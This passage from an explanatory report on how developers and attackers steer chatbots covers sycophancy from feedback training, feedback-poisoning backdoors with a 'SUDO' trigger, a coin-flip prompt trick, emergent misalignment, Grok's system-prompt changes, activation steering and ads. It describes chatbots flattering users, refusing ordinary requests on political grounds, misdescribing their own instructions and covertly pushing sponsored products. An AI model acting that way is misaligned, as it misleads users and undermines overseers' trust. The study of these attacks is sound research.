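*flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.9w*

The flattering answer gets a higher overall score than the sound answer when *w* is above 0.4. At 0.3, the flattering answer scores 0.87 and the sound one 0.92. At 0.5, they score 1.05 and 1.00. The sound answer has the higher quality score in both cases, so a developer who looked only at quality scores would see nothing wrong.

The penalty then determines how much the chatbot changes, so two developers with identical ratings could end up with very different chatbots. If the starting model gives the flattering answer 10% of the time and *w* is 0.5, a β of 0.05 raises that to 23%, while a β of 0.01 raises it to 94%.

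### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o seems to have gone wrong in much this way. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked like an improvement when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

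The new version complimented users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer when they read it, but an answer that encouraged them to quit their job may look worse a month later.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The model did well on standard sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions on live users, seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just trained the model to improve. A flattering model should do well on that measure.

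None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and released the update, which it has since called the wrong decision.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when its metrics are good, and to invite some users to try new versions early. The sycophancy test should catch another flattering model, but it won't catch a bias that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI accepts that its tests can't predict every problem.

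OpenAI gives the only detailed explanation of this case, which it describes as an early assessment, and doesn't say how much each change contributed. The users whose ratings played a part weren't attempting an attack.

### Ratings from a dishonest contractor

Someone who wants to attack a model could take a job rating its answers. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested whether a dishonest rater could plant a backdoor that makes a chatbot comply with any harmful request. In some conversations from a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences, they added the word "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the labels so that the more harmful answer was marked as the better one.

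The reward model was easy to corrupt. A clean version with 7 billion parameters gave the safer answer a higher score in about 73% of test pairs. Poisoning 0.5% of the conversations (212 of them) lowered that to 42.5% when the prompt contained the trigger. Without the trigger, the reward model was as accurate as before, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the poisoning.

Getting the backdoor into the chatbot was much harder and required poisoning about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations. The attacker can't write or score the chatbot's answers at this stage, so the chatbot has to produce harmful answers by itself before the corrupted reward model can reward them. A poisoning rate of 3% was enough if the researchers trained the chatbot for twice as long or targeted a single subject, such as murder. Once the backdoor worked, it also applied to harmful requests on subjects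 that the poisoned data hadn't covered.

Rando and Tramèr conclude that preference training is surprisingly robust, since few attackers could supply 5% of the ratings. Their experiment favored the attacker by assuming that nobody checks the labels and that the developer uses the same prompts at both stages. On the other hand, they had to use an existing dataset and couldn't write prompts designed for the model they were attacking.

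The result is also specific to training with a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method that many developers have adopted, trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of answers. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2024), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues reported that an attacker who chose the examples well could poison a model trained with DPO by corrupting 0.5% of the data. The robustness that Rando and Tramèr found may therefore have come mostly from the separate reward model stage.

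### Votes from ordinary users

Ordinary users can also vote only on answers that the chatbot gives. If someone invents an animal called a "wag", the model will normally reply that it doesn't exist, which leaves no false answer to vote for. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, got around this by having the attacker tell the model to flip a coin and give one of two dictated replies. One is that a wag is an African jungle animal that likes apples, and the other is that it isn't a recognised species. The attacker gives a thumbs-up whenever the false reply appears.

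The researchers simulated the developer's training with Zephyr-7B, a small open model, using 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 came from the attacker. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about wags, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a wag?" to the coin-flip prompt.

The attack also worked with false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. The model chose the false statement 80.7% of the time, up from 34%. As in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their proportion of the data. A hundred malicious votes among 10,000 honest ones still gave a success rate of 73%.

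The attack was less powerful than these figures suggest. People don't usually ask a chatbot to pick between two statements, and when the researchers asked open questions about wags or share prices, the model went back to its original answers, even when 40% of 5,000 votes were malicious. When half of 10,000 votes were malicious, the model gave false answers 16% of the time. It is hard to imagine an attacker supplying half of all the feedback at a company with hundreds of millions of users.

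The exception was insecure code, where the researchers rewarded the model for writing programs that skip a standard check that they are talking to the right server. After only 200 malicious votes, the model left out the check in 60% of its open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something the model already does is easier than teaching it a new fact. If so, users' votes are most likely to reinforce existing bad behavior, as happened with flattery in GPT-4o.

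The attack was much weaker with DPO, at 11% on the two-option questions and 5% on open ones, although the paper calls the effects comparable. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that DPO is easy to poison, but the attacker in that study could alter the preference data directly.

Hillel and colleagues also found that GPT-5 gives the false reply dictated by the coin-flip prompt about 43% of the time. This shows only that a user could get the model to produce a false answer to vote for. The researchers did not test any commercial company's training process. A developer could discard votes on answers that the user had dictated word for word, and an attacker would then need a subtler prompt.

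### Political limits in Chinese models

Developers can change their own models without tricks like these because they write the training examples and decide what to reward. Chinese law requires AI services to respect official political limits, so developers there have a strong reason to build those limits into post-training.

To measure the result, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

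A rate four times as high could be a large problem or a small one, depending on the underlying figures. In one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI also isn't neutral. Its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's measurements may still be right, but this is a good reason to look for others.

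CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The 26% can't be compared directly with DeepSeek V3.1's 12%, because CAISI had expanded its set of questions in the meantime. On the same questions, Kimi and an earlier model, DeepSeek R1-0528, scored about the same in Chinese.

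In October 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests models, published a broader comparison, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026). Ozerov put hundreds of sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models in five languages and scored the answers from −1 (least favourable to China's government) to +1 (most favourable). Most models, including American ones, gave more favourable answers in simplified Chinese than in English, as Waight and colleagues had found. But the gap was much larger in the Chinese models.

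That suggests that Chinese developers' choices add to any influence from state media in pretraining. It isn't proof, because they may also use more Chinese text in pretraining. Another weakness is that Ozerov's scale counts an answer as favourable if it describes the government positively from a Western liberal-democratic point of view, so an accurate statement that reflects well on the government could raise a model's score.

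A 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus* put 145 sensitive questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused 30–60% of the time and the Western ones 0–3%, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers were shorter, and they sometimes disputed the question, left out important facts or made things up.

Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model still refuses often, but that other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse the official position. Endorsement is worse for users than refusal, because they can see a refusal and look elsewhere. Other answers were openly critical. For example, when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, from another Chinese developer, answered yes and described the evidence as extensive.

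The answers also depended on the circumstances. Telling models that a US company was using them generally made their answers less favourable to China, and so did running Chinese models inside software for coding agents. Forcing a yes or no answer sometimes changed the results substantially, and some models began reasoning about which answer the test expected. A single score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in a particular product.

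Other companies that download a model's weights also get these limits. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb and Uber use, doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. A travel company might never notice, since few of its customers ask about the protests. But Ozerov also found that, in routine tasks, some models added official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI's latest image model did this too, presumably by accident.

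### Worse code for Tibet

Political training might also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested this on DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike ran the model's published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a bank in Taiwan, and sent each combination five times. The description went into the system prompt and didn't change what the code had to do.

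When the prompt included no description, 19% of the model's code had serious security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned, also led to less secure code.

The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. It sometimes wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then answered with a one-sentence refusal. CrowdStrike had used no outside filter, so the refusal must have come from the weights.

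This is good evidence about the refusals but weaker evidence about the security flaws. Each description had only 250 answers, from five attempts at each of 50 tasks, so chance alone could easily move a figure of 27.2% by five points in either direction. The Tibet result also appears to be the most extreme of 121, and the most extreme of many noisy results usually overstates the real effect. CrowdStrike reports that several descriptions had statistically significant effects but doesn't say whether it corrected for testing so many. Another language model judged the code, and its judgments were 91% accurate on the 85 answers that a person also checked.

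CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek taught its model to write bad code for particular groups, but says it lacks the information to establish the cause. It also hasn't shown that later models behave the same way. A company that bought the model could easily miss an effect like this, because standard coding tests don't mention Tibet. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says more generally, in its November report on Chinese models, that their behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary tests may not detect.

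### How American companies test themselves

American developers also shape political answers in post-training, since even a model that avoids taking sides has to be trained to do so. Post-training changes the model's weights, unlike changes to the system prompt, such as those behind Grok's outbursts. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their own models for political bias in late 2025.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to strongly liberal or conservative. A model then checked the answers for signs of bias, such as stating a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side or refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones, and found that emotionally charged questions caused most of the remaining bias.

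It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed any political bias. This is a share of all answers, and most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes, homework and code, so the share of biased answers to political questions must be higher.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides. For example, one request might ask for an essay supporting a Democratic policy and the other for one supporting the Republican alternative. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and willing. By this measure, two Claude models were even-handed 94% and 95% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

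Anthropic used its own model to judge its own model, which deserves some suspicion. But it published its method and questions so that others could repeat the test, and it didn't rank its own model first. The larger problem is that even-handed answers can still be wrong, since two essays can be equally thorough and equally full of mistakes.

Both tests were mainly about American politics, and a model that treats Democrats and Republicans alike can still treat governments differently. Meta's independent Oversight Board found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all less willing to criticise authoritarian governments than democratic ones. *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI*, a Gold Report newsletter drawing on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4, which readily wrote protest flyers against President Trump and King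 Charles III but refused to write them against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand, citing safety.

Nicolas Suzor, the law professor who led the study, says this happens because developers want to protect users in countries where criticising the head of state can lead to prison, and because they haven't paid enough attention to the problem. Protecting users is a decent motive, but it means a critic of Xi gets less help than a critic of Trump, even in a country where both are free to protest. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to refuse unnecessarily.

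### Training that spreads beyond its subject

CrowdStrike suggests that the insecure code may result from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour much more widely. OpenAI saw a harmless case of this kind of spread when goblin metaphors moved from one optional personality to the rest of its model. Betley, Tan and colleagues found a harmful one in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

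Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never did this. The researchers had chosen those eight questions partly because they brought out the behaviour. On a wider set of questions, the rate was about 6%.

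The hostile answers disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone wasn't the cause. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that secretly gives people bad code. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only after a trigger, and the model gave hostile answers only when the trigger was present. An attacker could therefore combine this effect with a backdoor.

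The version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50% with a newer model, GPT-4.1, so the problem persisted as models improved. Once someone notices the problem, it may be fairly easy to repair. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that further training on a few hundred harmless examples brought a misaligned model back to normal.

It is uncertain whether this explains DeepSeek's code. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on bad code led it to express hostile opinions, while CrowdStrike's explanation is that political training led to bad code. CrowdStrike didn't test this directly, which would mean training two copies of one model, one with the political examples and one without, and comparing the code they write when a prompt mentions Tibet.

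Training can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a small OpenAI model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Numbers from a misaligned model made another copy give misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

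This generally worked only when both models had started from the same weights or very similar ones. In that case, training the second model to imitate any of the first model's output, even numbers, tends to move its weights towards the first's. The effect therefore poses little risk to a developer that trains on a rival's output. The risk is greater when a developer uses an existing model to write examples for its successor, and reading the examples wouldn't reveal the problem. OpenAI says some of its example answers come from existing models.

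Political limits can also pass between unrelated models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. CrowdStrike tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and found much the same weaknesses as in R1, often in a more extreme form. The limits presumably passed through the visible content of the answers, since subliminal learning is unlikely between models that, like Llama and R1, started from different weights.

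Distilled models don't always inherit the original model's limits. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that responded that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it responded that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". But one uncensored answer doesn't show that every limit is gone. Ozerov tested versions of Qwen that other developers had retrained to be less favourable to China. Some scored lower on favourability to China, but the original slant still appeared at times.

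## Steering a finished model with instructions, internal signals and advertising

A developer can also change a chatbot's answers without retraining the model. The quickest way is to rewrite its standing instructions, called the system prompt. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is now the best-documented example of this kind of steering. Changes to its system prompt caused a series of public scandals in 2025.

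### Why a few lines of text have so much influence

The software joins the system prompt, the conversation and any retrieved pages into one long text, with markers showing who wrote each part. Each word the model writes can depend on everything before it, so an instruction at the top can affect every answer in the conversation.

Models learn to follow the system prompt during post-training. Developers reward the model for following it in many practice conversations, including some in which the user asks for the opposite. The model learns to obey whatever is in that position, so it can follow instructions it has never seen. But it also has to infer how broadly each instruction applies. If a pharmacy chain tells its chatbot to send questions about alcohol to the pharmacist, the scope is fairly clear. An instruction to distrust the media is broader and could change answers about elections, vaccines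 or history in ways its writer can't fully foresee.

Only the developer can edit the system prompt behind its own public chatbot, and the company's internal rules determine how many employees can do so. A line added to the prompt can take effect for every user with their next message.

### Grok in February and May 2025

Grok answers questions in public posts on X, Elon Musk's social network, so other users notice odd behaviour quickly. In February 2025, some users found that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

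*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed this and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI for changing the prompt without asking anyone. He also said that Musk was not involved, that xAI had removed the instruction once people pointed it out, and that this showed the benefit of keeping the prompts open. However, according to The Decoder (2025), the prompt also included an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin described as a precaution against showing it by accident.

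Outsiders know that the instruction existed because xAI admitted it. They have only xAI's word for who wrote it and whether Musk knew.

It is also unclear whether removing the instruction restored Grok's earlier behaviour. When Nolan asked about Musk shortly afterwards, Grok replied that he "amplifies disinformation". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that by April Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI was using other controls, such as further training. That is possible, but Grok also searches the web and may have found different pages, and chatbots' answers vary between attempts.

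On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk has promoted, in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples that include questions about a baseball player's salary and how many times HBO has renamed its streaming service. CNBC got the same behaviour in its own tests. Grok denied having been programmed to do this when CNBC asked, but told other users that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real, so a chatbot's account of its own instructions is evidently unreliable.

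xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

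xAI did not identify the person responsible. Heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that the company also did not explain how someone without permission could get such extensive access unnoticed. The published prompts were mostly technical instructions, and heise found no sign of political influence in them. But xAI published them after removing the change, so they couldn't show what had gone wrong.

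Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, which it attributed to "mainstream" sources. The Decoder suggests that this was an accidental effect of the same change, because Grok produced a copy of the temporary prompt that included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. xAI did not say whether the two incidents were connected.

### July 2025 and the measured shifts

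The changes in July were xAI's own policy. In June, Grok had told a user that right-wing violence in America tends to be more deadly, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July, the prompt encouraged "politically incorrect" answers. xAI also added an instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" (Fortune, 2025).

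Two days later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction. The company said that for about 16 hours, an update to the code around the model had instructed Grok to match the tone of users' posts and not to worry about offending people, and that this had led it to echo extremists. Outsiders could read the posts and the published prompt but couldn't inspect that code.

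When people asked Grok 4, which came out the same week, for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. Several people reproduced this, and *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* reports that they suspected either training or hidden instructions. xAI said that the model, reasoning that it had no opinions of its own and was made by xAI, looked up the views of the company or Musk. This is plausible, since nobody found an instruction to consult Musk, and it would mean that a chatbot can favour its owner without being told to. xAI responded by changing the prompt, which leaves any underlying tendency in the weights.

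To measure the effect of these changes, New York Times reporters ran Grok with several system prompts that xAI had used at different times and asked it 41 political questions from a survey organisation, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. This separates the effect of the instructions from other changes, provided that the underlying model stays the same. According to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), the updates up to 11 July had moved answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left.

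A version of Grok for businesses, which didn't have these instructions, gave more neutral answers to the same questions. This is good evidence that the instructions caused much of the public version's slant. The leftward shifts suggest that xAI couldn't control the result very precisely, although with only 41 questions, some of the shifts may be due to chance.

More recent tests compare whole versions of Grok, so they can't separate the effects of the prompt from those of training. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used scripted users who revealed their politics in small talk, asked about abortion and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored most of the answers from 0 (against legal abortion) to 10 (in favour), but only one scored the answers used to compare versions of Grok.

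In February 2026, Grok 3 adapted to both sides when it took a position at all. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. In July, Grok 4.3 no longer agreed with liberals but still agreed with conservatives. Its answers averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 for strongly liberal users, depending on how often they had pressed it, and 0.83 for strongly conservative ones.

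An overall average would have hidden this, because both versions score close to 5 (5.10 and 4.72) if refusals count as neutral. Both versions refused often, so the averages for some groups rest on very few answers. Grok 3, for example, took a position with strongly conservative users only twice. Timoneda notes that the shift fits Musk's public statements but that outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended it.

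Other assistants besides Grok treated users differently. OpenAI's model averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but almost never for anyone else. On climate change, Grok's answers averaged 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user, but 6.78 for strong sceptics. Scores for OpenAI's, Anthropic's, DeepSeek's and Mistral's models hardly changed.

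Musk's influence may also extend to Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI produces with Grok. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares Grokipedia's biographies with Wikipedia's by estimating whether each sentence's writer supports conservatives or liberals. Grokipedia's version was further right for 89% of 572 Republican politicians but for only about half of Democratic ones. Across all 98,013 biographies, the average shift was almost zero.

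The comparison doesn't show which encyclopedia is more accurate, because it uses Wikipedia as a baseline without assuming it is neutral. The pattern looks like a general slant rather than an effort to help particular candidates, since the study didn't find extra help for those Musk was backing. The shift was 0.172 for the 27 Republicans in races where his political group had spent at least $100,000 and 0.156 for 31 others in similarly close races, a difference that could easily be chance.

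### Changing the model's internal activity

A developer can steer a model with instructions in its system prompt, which anyone who sees the prompt can read. The developer can also change the numbers the model computes while it runs, and reading the prompt would not reveal this.

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that many traits correspond roughly to a direction in these numbers. To find the direction for flattery, they can record the activations while the model writes flattering answers and again while it writes frank ones, then subtract one average from the other:

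*v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it*

While the model answers a new question, the software adds a multiple of *v* to its activations *h* at a chosen layer:

*h′ = h + a × v*

The number *a* sets the strength. A positive value encourages the trait, a negative value suppresses it, and zero has no effect. The weights never change, so the developer can turn the effect on or off between answers.

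If *a* is too large, the added numbers outweigh the model's own. Real models use thousands of activations, but this example uses two. If *h* is (2, 5) and *v* is (1, −2), setting *a* to 1 gives (3, 3), while setting it to 10 gives (12, −15), which depends very little on *h*. The later layers then receive activations unlike any they handled in training. As *a* grows, the trait first becomes stronger, then appears where it isn't relevant, and finally the answers become incoherent.

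In May 2024, Anthropic demonstrated steering to the public by offering a version of Claude called Golden Gate Claude for about a day. Anthropic had found a pattern of activations in Claude that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and it turned this pattern up far beyond its usual level. It found the pattern with a separate program that breaks activations into millions of recurring parts, rather than by subtracting averages, but the steering works in much the same way. When users asked how to spend $10, the chatbot suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

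Weaker steering could be much harder to notice. In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested patterns related to social bias and found a moderate range of strengths that changed Claude's answers without much loss of general ability. Beyond that range, the model sometimes became unusable. Some patterns also affected biases other than the intended one, so this kind of steering can be as imprecise as a vague instruction.

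Chen, Arditi and colleagues largely automated the subtraction method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Given a short description of a trait, a language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage it, along with questions likely to bring it out. The researchers used these to find directions for evil, sycophancy and making things up in two small open models. Adding a direction produced the trait, and subtracting it reduced the trait in models that had picked it up from bad training data. But strong subtraction also lowered scores on a general knowledge test. Adding the unwanted direction during training worked better, apparently because training then shifted the model's own weights less towards the trait.

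No company is publicly known to steer political or commercial answers in a consumer chatbot this way. Golden Gate Claude shows that such steering is technically possible in a public product, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can try it. If a company did it secretly, publishing its full system prompt would not reveal the steering.

### How advertising in chatbots works now

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear only on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan.

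In the original design of ChatGPT's ads, described in OpenAI's *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), the system matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have interacted with. It then shows the most relevant ad, labelled as sponsored and visually separate from the answer. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) adds that a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages and runs auctions for the ad space.

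OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see people's conversations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company "will not accept money to influence the answer", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. Users can switch off personalisation, and those on the Free plan can avoid ads by accepting fewer messages a day. Under the original rules, ads can't appear near sensitive topics such as health, so our user with the painkiller shouldn't see one.

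In September 2026, OpenAI began testing a more conversational ad format called sponsored agents, which lets people who click on an ad chat with an agent that represents the business (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). OpenAI builds the agent from the business's instructions and product list, and the business sees the themes of conversations but not the text, according to Digiday's *OpenAI's new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation*. Businesses can also publish the same kind of agent for free, under a separate label.

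AI companies have made different choices about advertising. Google has shown ads in AI Overviews since 2024, and Microsoft puts labelled ads in Copilot. Meta announced in 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, which doesn't affect the assistant's answers. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads and of advertisers' influence.

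ChatGPT's ads so far bring shops much less revenue per visit than Google's, which could put pressure on OpenAI's promise. *Reklama w ChatGPT daje sklepom w USA o 64 proc. mniej przychodu* (2026) describes a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, which covers 1,898 online shops and has not finished peer review. Among the 102 shops with full sales records, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought in $0.89 on average, compared with $2.45 from a Google search ad.

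They also found that visits from ChatGPT's unpaid recommendations fell by about 6–8% after ads began, according to Kommersant's *ChatGPT не дружит с рекламной выручкой*. This doesn't show that ads changed the recommendations, since some people may have clicked on an ad instead. Schulze says that ads might be more effective if they were blended into the answers, but that OpenAI could lose its users' trust. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it is exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. That could mean more sponsored agents rather than paid answers.

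### What happens when ads get into the answer

An ad can influence a model's answer if the model reads the ad before it writes, even when the two are visually separate. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the same medical cases with and without a clearly labelled drug ad placed before them. The models chose the advertised drug 47.6% of the time with the ad and 35% without it, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds*. Google's models shifted most in an earlier version of the study, and Anthropic's changed comparatively little.

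The models generally resisted ads for inferior or unsupported treatments. The ads mostly changed which of several reasonable drugs the models picked, so a doctor checking an answer would find nothing wrong with it. In the written answers that the researchers checked, the models mentioned the ad only about 30% of the time. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) reports that the researchers want developers to compare answers with and without ads. The researchers did not test ChatGPT's advertising system. This effect can't occur there if OpenAI keeps ads out of the text that the model reads, but users have to trust OpenAI to do that.

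A company could also instruct the model to sell products. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* with 2,012 frequent e-book readers, who each chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models.

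| How the researchers promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results, without a label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

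Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. When the chatbot tried to persuade openly but without labels, only 22.3% reported any bias, though those who did usually identified the right books.

Persuasion made a very large difference compared with search, while putting sponsored books first made little. The label and warning lowered the share by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. This suggests that keeping the sales pitch out of the answer protects users much better than labelling it, though it doesn't prove that labels never work. The books were free, and the sponsored ones were no worse on average than the others because the researchers chose them at random. People might resist more when spending their own money, or notice more if the product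 were bad.

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier study, tested a chatbot that put product ads in its replies. One version showed a small "Sponsored" link in the corner. Participants also struggled to detect these ads and rated the unlabelled answers more highly, but they found the ads manipulative once they learned about them.

People's reactions also depend on where the ad appears. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed the same ad before, early in, late in or after each answer in 258 conversations. People tended to dislike positions that made the ad easier to notice. When the ad had a label, their preference moved towards the end of the answer. A developer who trained a chatbot on such preferences without valuing openness for its own sake might therefore learn to make ads less noticeable.

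### When steering is legitimate

Every developer steers its chatbot, so judging a particular case means asking what the company tells users, whether users can avoid the steering, and who benefits from it.

| Example | What users know | Can they avoid it? | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to explain how to build a bomb | The general rule | No | The public |
| A labelled ad beside a ChatGPT answer | That a business paid for it | Yes, by paying or accepting fewer messages | OpenAI and the advertiser, though ads help pay for free access |
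| A sponsored agent | That it represents a business | Yes, by not clicking | The business, and perhaps the customer |
| Grok's February 2025 instruction | Nothing, until users found it | Only by using another chatbot | Musk and Trump |
| A chatbot that conceals a sales pitch | Nothing | No | The sponsor |

None of these tests is enough by itself. Users can't switch off the refusal to help with bombs, but it protects people who aren't part of the conversation. A company may also have good reason to keep the exact wording of a safety rule secret, since publishing the wording could help people get around the rule, but it can still tell users what the rule is for. The February instruction fails more clearly, because it hid criticism of the chatbot's owner from people who had asked about him.

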